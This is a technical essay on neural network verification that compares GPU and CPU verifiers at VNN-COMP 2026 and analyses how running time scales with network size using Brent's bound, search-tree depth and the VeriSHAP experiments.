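High counts can also include false proofs. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The competition had little chance of catching a false proof on the transformer benchmark, because the benchmark's designers had removed most properties with known violations.

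### The choice of hardware at equal cost

VNN-COMP 2026 offers some evidence about hardware because each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to run. One had 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, another had 32 virtual CPUs and an Nvidia A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the third had 8 virtual CPUs and an older V100 GPU. Ten of the 13 tools used the A10G machine and none used the V100 machine. The three on the machine without a GPU, SuperSimple, nnenum and SobolBox, placed 9th, 11th and 12th.

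Most developers seem to expect more from a GPU than from extra CPU cores at the same price, and the ranking fits that expectation. But each tool ran only on the machine its team picked, so the ranking compares whole programs rather than hardware alone. SuperSimple does no splitting by design, and SobolBox mainly searches for violations and cannot give sound proofs. Of the three, only nnenum is a complete verifier. It entered about half of the 24 main benchmarks and scored nothing on the rest. It also lost points for 58 wrong answers, but it would still have finished 11th without those penalties.

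The tools on the GPU machine also vary. NNV placed 5th, but it uses the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees. Agate came last because a bug made its reported violations invalid. Vibecheck placed 2nd with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers built in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool, so years of tuning cannot be the only reason GPU tools lead.

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, provides the closest comparison of the same tool on different machines. In 2025 it ran on the CPU machine and placed 3rd, ahead of two tools that used the A10G, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it moved to the A10G machine and placed 3rd again. The benchmarks, the competitors and PyRAT itself had all changed, so the unchanged rank does not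 show that the GPU gave no benefit. The 2025 result does show that a CPU tool could still compete well that year.

The per-benchmark results are more informative than the final ranking. The table compares α,β-CROWN with the better of SuperSimple and nnenum, counting both proofs and violations. It leaves out SobolBox because its "proofs" are unsound.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Best CPU tool | α,β-CROWN |
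|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 183 | 186 |
| MalBeWare | About 4,000 | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 147 | 152 |
| Two-Level Lattice | 2 | 32 | 14 | 32 |
| Relusplitter | 5 to about 3,000 | 120 | 52 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 33 | 160 |
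| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 35 | 177 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

CPU tools matched α,β-CROWN on two benchmarks and came close on three more. Those five include both small networks and image classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, so neither size nor input dimension alone decides whether a CPU is enough. On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved all 139 true properties but gave one wrong answer. SuperSimple found violations in 33 CIFAR-100 problems and 35 TinyImageNet problems, but proved no properties on either benchmark.

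The choice of problems exaggerates that last gap. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and removed the images that a plain CROWN pass on a GPU could verify, which a simple tool like SuperSimple would have had the best chance of proving. The two benchmarks therefore mostly measure splitting and tighter bounds. A GPU makes both much faster, but SuperSimple does not split, even on a GPU.

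## Whether running time grows more slowly with network size on a GPU

A GPU of fixed size cannot lower the rate at which a fixed algorithm's running time grows with network size. Measured running time can still grow more slowly after a move to a GPU, because the growth may not appear in measurements on small networks and because a GPU can make a tighter but slower bounding method practical.

### Brent's bound

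In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent found a limit on the time that a calculation takes on parallel hardware. Let W be the work, p the number of processors, and D the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The time T, counted in steps, satisfies

W/p ≤ T ≤ W/p + D.

The lower limit holds because p processors perform at most p operations per step. The upper limit comes from sorting the operations into D groups so that each group depends only on earlier ones. A group of w operations takes at most w/p + 1 steps, because the last round may be only partly filled. Adding up the groups gives W/p + D. The bound ignores the time to move data.

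For CROWN and DeepPoly, W is on the order of n²N³ for n layers of width N. The chain is much shorter, with D about (n²/2) log₂ N. About n²/2 matrix products must follow one another, and each entry of a product is a sum of N terms. Processors can add these terms in pairs, so that 8 terms become 4, then 2, then 1, and finish the sum in log₂ N rounds.

With unlimited processors, a network with six layers of 500 neurons would need 15 products, each with one step of multiplication and nine rounds of addition, or 150 steps in all. Widening the layers to 5,000 neurons would raise this only to 210 steps, although the work would rise 1,000-fold, while doubling the number of layers would raise it to 660. GPUPoly would gain less from unlimited processors because it adds the N terms one after another, so a network 10 times wider would still take about 10 times as long.

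A real GPU has a fixed number of processors p, and the running time T can never fall below W/p, where W is the total work. Once W/p dominates the running time, doubling the width multiplies the time by eight, as it does on a CPU. Keeping the time constant would require eight times as many processors with each doubling.

### Where the curve bends

On a GPU, each link in the chain takes far longer than one arithmetic operation, because the GPU has to start a new routine and fetch data for every product. The table gives the time for one product of two N × N matrices, assuming that this overhead is 10 microseconds per product on the GPU, a round figure chosen for illustration, and zero on the CPU. It uses the peak rates of the V100 GPU and the 14-core Xeon from the GPUPoly comparison, about 3.5 trillion and 0.3 trillion multiply-and-add pairs per second. The last column gives the exponent e such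 that the GPU's time grows as N^e from the row above.

| Width | CPU | GPU | GPU speed-up | GPU exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.9 μs | 10.1 μs | 0.09 | – |
| 128 | 7.0 μs | 10.6 μs | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 256 | 56 μs | 14.8 μs | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 447 μs | 48 μs | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 3,579 μs | 317 μs | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| 2,048 | 28,633 μs | 2,464 μs | 11.6 | 3.0 |

Both chips run the same cubic algorithm. On logarithmic axes, the GPU's curve is nearly flat up to a width of about 200, then bends upward until it runs parallel to the CPU's. Doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 would multiply the GPU's running time by almost eight. A single straight line fitted to the GPU's times for widths of 64 to 1,024 has a slope of 1.2, which wrongly suggests nearly linear growth.

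The GPU's speed-up also rises with width in this model, from less than 1 to almost 12, and then levels off. A speed-up that increases with network size is therefore expected while the GPU is not fully used, and is evidence of a lower growth rate only if it keeps increasing once the GPU is fully used.

Batching moves the bend to smaller networks. During branch and bound, the verifier usually carries one row of coefficients per subproblem, so a batch of B subproblems needs B × N² multiplications per product. At the rates above, the arithmetic takes as long as the start-up at a width of about 300 for 400 subproblems and about 90 for 4,096. Beyond the bend, the time per batch grows with the square of the width. As the network grows, fewer subproblems fit in memory, and eventually none do.

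### Measured growth from Base to Wide

Xu and colleagues report that the gap between eight CPU cores and a GPU was more obvious on the Wide and Deep networks than on Base. Spare GPU capacity would explain this for Wide, which has 1.97 times as many ReLUs as Base. As a rough check, the table converts the rates at which verifiers process subproblems into an exponent, assuming that time per subproblem grows as a power of the number of ReLUs. The rates of Xu and colleagues for Base come from the Hard set of properties.

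| Program and hardware | Test | Base, per second | Wide, per second | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, CPU | Xu and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| BaBSR, CPU | Wang and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| β-CROWN, one CPU core | Wang and colleagues | 32 | 15 | 1.1 |
| β-CROWN, 16 CPU cores | Wang and colleagues | 46 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Fast and Complete, GPU | Xu and colleagues | 153 | 143 | 0.1 |
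| β-CROWN, GPU | Wang and colleagues | 1,759 | 1,493 | 0.2 |

The β-CROWN rows are the most useful because they compare the same method on the same properties. From Base to Wide, β-CROWN's time per subproblem roughly doubled on a CPU but rose by only 18% on a GPU. Brent's bound implies that this difference in growth disappears for large enough networks, but two networks are too few to show at what size.

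The BaBSR rows show that a slope from only two networks is unreliable. Both tests ran the same program on the same networks, but the exponent is 2.3 in one and 0.6 in the other. The tests used different properties and computers, and many runs timed out.

Arithmetic also does not seem to have limited the speed of the GPU verifier of Xu and colleagues. Its batches held 400 subproblems on Base and 200 on Wide, so at the rates in the table a full batch on Wide took about half as long as one on Base. Yet a batch on Wide should have needed at least as much arithmetic, because that network has twice as many ReLUs. Work that depends on the number of subproblems instead of the network's size, such as choosing splits and managing the pool, probably took much of the time. The verifier's fallback LP solver may also have slowed it on the hardest properties.

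Xu and colleagues found a larger GPU advantage on Deep than on Base, whereas β-CROWN's GPU advantage was much smaller on Deep. Brent's bound predicts a smaller advantage on Deep, since extra layers lengthen the chain of operations that must run in sequence. The difference probably comes from β-CROWN's far smaller search trees on Deep, which left the GPU little to do in parallel.

Running time can also grow steeply with network size on a GPU. Between the two PGD-trained residual networks that Müller and colleagues tested, GPUPoly's running time grew roughly as the sixth power of network size.

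### One more level of the tree per doubling

Brent's bound also applies to the search tree, with W as the number of splits, p as the batch size and D as the depth. With a batch size of 400, the balanced tree with 12 levels and 4,095 splits takes at most 4,095/400 + 12, or about 22, rounds. It actually took 18. In a chain-like tree, every split leaves one child proved and one unproved, so W equals D and a larger batch does not reduce the number of rounds.

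Each doubling of GPU speed adds one level to the balanced tree that a verifier can finish in a given time. At β-CROWN's GPU rate on Base, a verifier bounds about 6.3 million subproblems in an hour, enough for a tree with 21 levels of splits. If GPU speed doubles every two years, the hardware will be 32 times faster after ten years, and the tree can have 26 levels.

Suppose that a network with 1,000 unstable neurons needs those 21 splits on every branch, and that the number of splits rises in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. The ten years of hardware progress then raise the limit to about 1,240 unstable neurons. Each doubling adds the same 48 neurons, however large the network already is, so exponential improvement in hardware gives linear gains in network size.

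When the search trees are lopsided, each doubling of the hardware adds more levels, but still a constant number if the trees keep their shape as they grow. Reluplex's trees on the ACAS Xu networks were about 47 levels deep, while balanced trees with as many splits would have only about 15. Trees that kept this shape would double in size roughly every three levels, so doubling the hardware would add about three levels instead of one.

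### When the network has few inputs

The tree does not always grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) proves that two kinds of network (one is a network with a single hidden layer) can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed.

Their argument is geometric. Each hidden neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat surface in the input space, which is a line if there are two inputs. The surfaces of N neurons divide the space into regions, and within a region every neuron stays in one state, so the network is linear there and one can check it with linear programs. For d inputs, the number of regions is at most

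C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. With two inputs, 100 neurons give at most 5,051 regions and 200 neurons at most 20,101, about four times as many. With five inputs, the limits are about 79 million and 2.6 billion, a factor of 33. An algorithm that lists the regions in polynomial time completes the proof. The worst-case time that Ferlez and Shoukry derive grows with the number of neurons as N^(d+2), multiplied by the time to solve one linear program.

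The number of regions in such a network also limits the branch-and-bound tree. If the verifier discards every subproblem that contains no inputs, the remaining leaves cannot outnumber the regions, so the tree may double with every split at first but cannot keep doing so.

Each doubling of speed then gains more than one level. If time rises in proportion to the number of regions, a 1,000-fold speed-up allows about 32 times as many neurons in a network with two inputs and 4 times as many in one with five. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, it allows less than 1% more. Results on control problems with a handful of inputs are therefore a poor guide to how a verifier will scale on images.

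Ferlez and Shoukry also analyse Two-Level Lattice networks, which take minima and maxima of a list of linear functions. They report that their implementation scaled polynomially on these networks in experiments. They caution that the theorems relate running time to a network's size, not to the complexity of the function it computes. In some deep networks, the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a Two-Level Lattice network would need exponentially many neurons to compute the same function.

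### Two nearly flat curves

Two studies from the same research group have varied network size over a wide range. Both use bound propagation and branch and bound, but neither solves the standard verification problem.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes SHAP values, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a network's output. A feature's SHAP value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the feature's real value replaces a background value, taken over every set of other features that already have their real values. With 22 features, there are 2²² (about 4.2 million) sets. VeriSHAP groups these sets into branches by fixing some features as real or background, bounds the output over each branch, and splits the branches whose bounds are too loose. Its running time is at most proportional to the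 number of branches times the time to bound one.

Boetius and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 neurons to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms using 22 features. On one Nvidia L40S GPU, the time to find the exact SHAP values grew linearly with the number of parameters. Most of the networks classified every test example correctly, so Boetius and colleagues suggest that these networks had similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the prediction changes. They think a network's size affects the number of branches only through the complexity of that boundary. Running time jumped sharply only between one neuron and two, as did the number of iterations.

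The experiment shows that the search tree hardly grew as the network did. Cubic growth may not have disappeared, because with one hidden layer each backward pass multiplies a row of coefficients by a matrix with 22 columns, so the work per branch is already linear in the width. The cubic term needs at least two wide hidden layers, and VeriSHAP's bounding method, CROWN-IBP, would avoid it even then.

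An earlier study, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025), found an even flatter curve. It verified a fairness property of networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The property is that the rate of positive predictions for a disadvantaged group is at least a given fraction, often 80%, of the rate for the advantaged group. On a task with four input variables, running time was largely unaffected when the network grew from one layer of 10 neurons to one layer of 10,000, or from one layer of 10 to ten layers of 10. All the experiments ran on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-4820K processor and used no GPU, so parallel hardware cannot be the reason for the flat curve.

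Boetius and colleagues call this result unexpected and give a reason it may not generalize. Larger networks were no more accurate on the task, so the extra neurons may not have made the decision boundary more complex. They conclude that a proper test needs harder data on which larger networks perform better. The networks were also too small to test the growth in arithmetic. Ten layers of 10 neurons need 45 products of 10 × 10 matrices, or 45,000 multiplications, which is fewer than it takes to run a 500 × 500 layer once.

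The number of inputs had a much larger effect. One input variable gave two possible inputs, and eight gave 2.4 billion. The verifier solved each problem with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

### What determines the size of the tree

The other VeriSHAP experiments also suggest that network size alone is a poor predictor of running time. Three mushroom networks each had a single layer of eight neurons but used different activation functions. Finding exact SHAP values took 25 seconds with ReLU, 70 seconds with Swish (a smooth function similar to ReLU) and 670 seconds with tanh. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bound the SHAP values to within 10% of the output of a network with two layers of 32 neurons. On a lung-cancer dataset with 56 features, it did not reach that precision within 600 seconds, although the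 network had only two layers of four neurons.

However, the complexity of the decision boundary cannot be the whole explanation, because Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify without changing their decision boundaries. The bounds also depend on how a network computes its output.

The looseness of the first bound reflects both. Boetius and colleagues found a correlation of 0.956, on logarithmic axes, between this looseness and the number of branches that VeriSHAP needed to reach the 10% precision on their tabular datasets. The correlation covers a small number of networks, but it fits the rest of the evidence. A larger network needs little extra search if its first bound is no looser, but it can need far more if the bound loosens.

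### Tighter bounds that only a GPU can afford

The strongest argument that GPUs slow the growth of running time in practice is that faster bounding lets a verifier spend more operations on tightening the bounds before and during the search. Tighter bounds leave fewer unstable neurons and so require fewer splits. If they remove a fixed share of the splits, running time grows more slowly with network size, in addition to being shorter at each size.

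The operation count shows when this depends on the GPU. Computing both the upper and lower bounds for six layers of 500 neurons takes about 3.75 billion multiplications. Suppose the verifier tunes the slopes with 100 gradient steps, each taking three times the work of a plain pass. The table gives the time this takes at the peak rates of the Xeon and the V100, ignoring start-up and memory.

| Width of the six layers | CPU | GPU |
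|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 s | 0.3 s |
| 2,000 | 240 s | 21 s |
| 4,000 | 1,920 s | 165 s |
| 8,000 | 15,360 s | 1,317 s |

With a five-minute limit, both the CPU and the GPU can use tuned bounds at a width of 500. At 4,000, only the GPU can, and a CPU verifier would have to use looser bounds and search a larger tree. At 8,000, neither can. Between the largest widths the CPU and the GPU can handle, running time grows at different rates on the two machines. This range is narrow because the work grows with the cube of the width, so a chip that is 12 times faster can handle a width only about 2.3 times larger.

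Xu and colleagues' experiments confirm that tuning is worth its extra work on a GPU. With full batches in both cases, switching from untuned to tuned slopes cut the average time 50-fold on the Easy set, 35-fold on Medium and 37-fold on Deep. The reduction was only 5-fold on Hard and 9-fold on Wide, but the untuned version averaged 3,014 and 3,457 seconds on those sets, close to the 3,600-second limit. Because timeouts cap these averages, it is unclear from these data whether the benefit of tuning rises with network size. The verifier's runs on one CPU core showed that networks of this size benefit from tuned bounds even without a GPU.

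Tighter bounds are not always better, even on a GPU. Boetius and colleagues ran VeriSHAP with several bounding methods on the same hardware, with a limit of 400 seconds. On the smallest of the six datasets, plain interval propagation was the fastest to compute exact values, taking 14 seconds compared with 20 for CROWN-IBP and 22 for α-CROWN. None of the methods finished on the two largest problems, and for these the table shows the largest error remaining at the end, as a share of the network's output.

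| Dataset | Features | Interval propagation | CROWN-IBP | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 27 | 17.7% | 1.52% | 1.95% |
| Sonar | 60 | 28.8% | 1.13% | 1.37% |

α-CROWN gave the tightest bounds per branch but bounded fewer branches in the time available, so CROWN-IBP finished slightly ahead. Linear bounds became worthwhile as the problems got larger, as the argument predicts, but further tuning did not. The full version of CROWN, with a backward pass from every hidden layer, ran out of memory on all the networks in this test, although the GPU had 48 GB.

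### An experiment that would separate the two

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a cleaner test on a related problem, SAT solving, which means deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, they compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware.

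The same design would work for neural network verifiers, with an LP-based verifier as the old algorithm, α,β-CROWN as the new one, and a CPU and a GPU as the hardware. The β-CROWN results above already cover three of the four combinations for Base and Wide. They don't include the LP-based verifier on a GPU, because LP solvers such as Gurobi gain little from a GPU. Newer GPU-based LP solvers could now provide that result.

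Two networks are too few to fit a curve, so the experiment would need a series. One series could double the width at least five times with the number of layers fixed, and another could increase the number of layers with the width fixed. All the networks would need the same training method, since training can change the number of unstable neurons more than width does. One set of runs would keep the perturbation radius fixed, and another would adjust it to keep the share of unstable neurons constant, which would separate the effect of more arithmetic from the effect of harder verification problems.

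Each run should record the number of subproblems, the time per subproblem, the number of unstable neurons and how full the batches were. Timeouts distort averages, so the results should give the share of properties solved at several time limits. Any fitted line should start above the width at which the GPU is full.

If the GPU only divides the running time by a constant, its speedup over the CPU will level off as the networks widen, for either algorithm. If the new algorithm lowers the growth rate, its curve of running time against width will be flatter than the old algorithm's on both machines. To test whether the GPU makes tighter bounds practical, the experiment would need two versions of every run, one with the same number of gradient steps on both machines and one with the best settings for each machine. The effect would appear only in the second version, as a gap between the machines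 in the number of subproblems, starting at the width where the tighter bounds become too slow to compute on the CPU.
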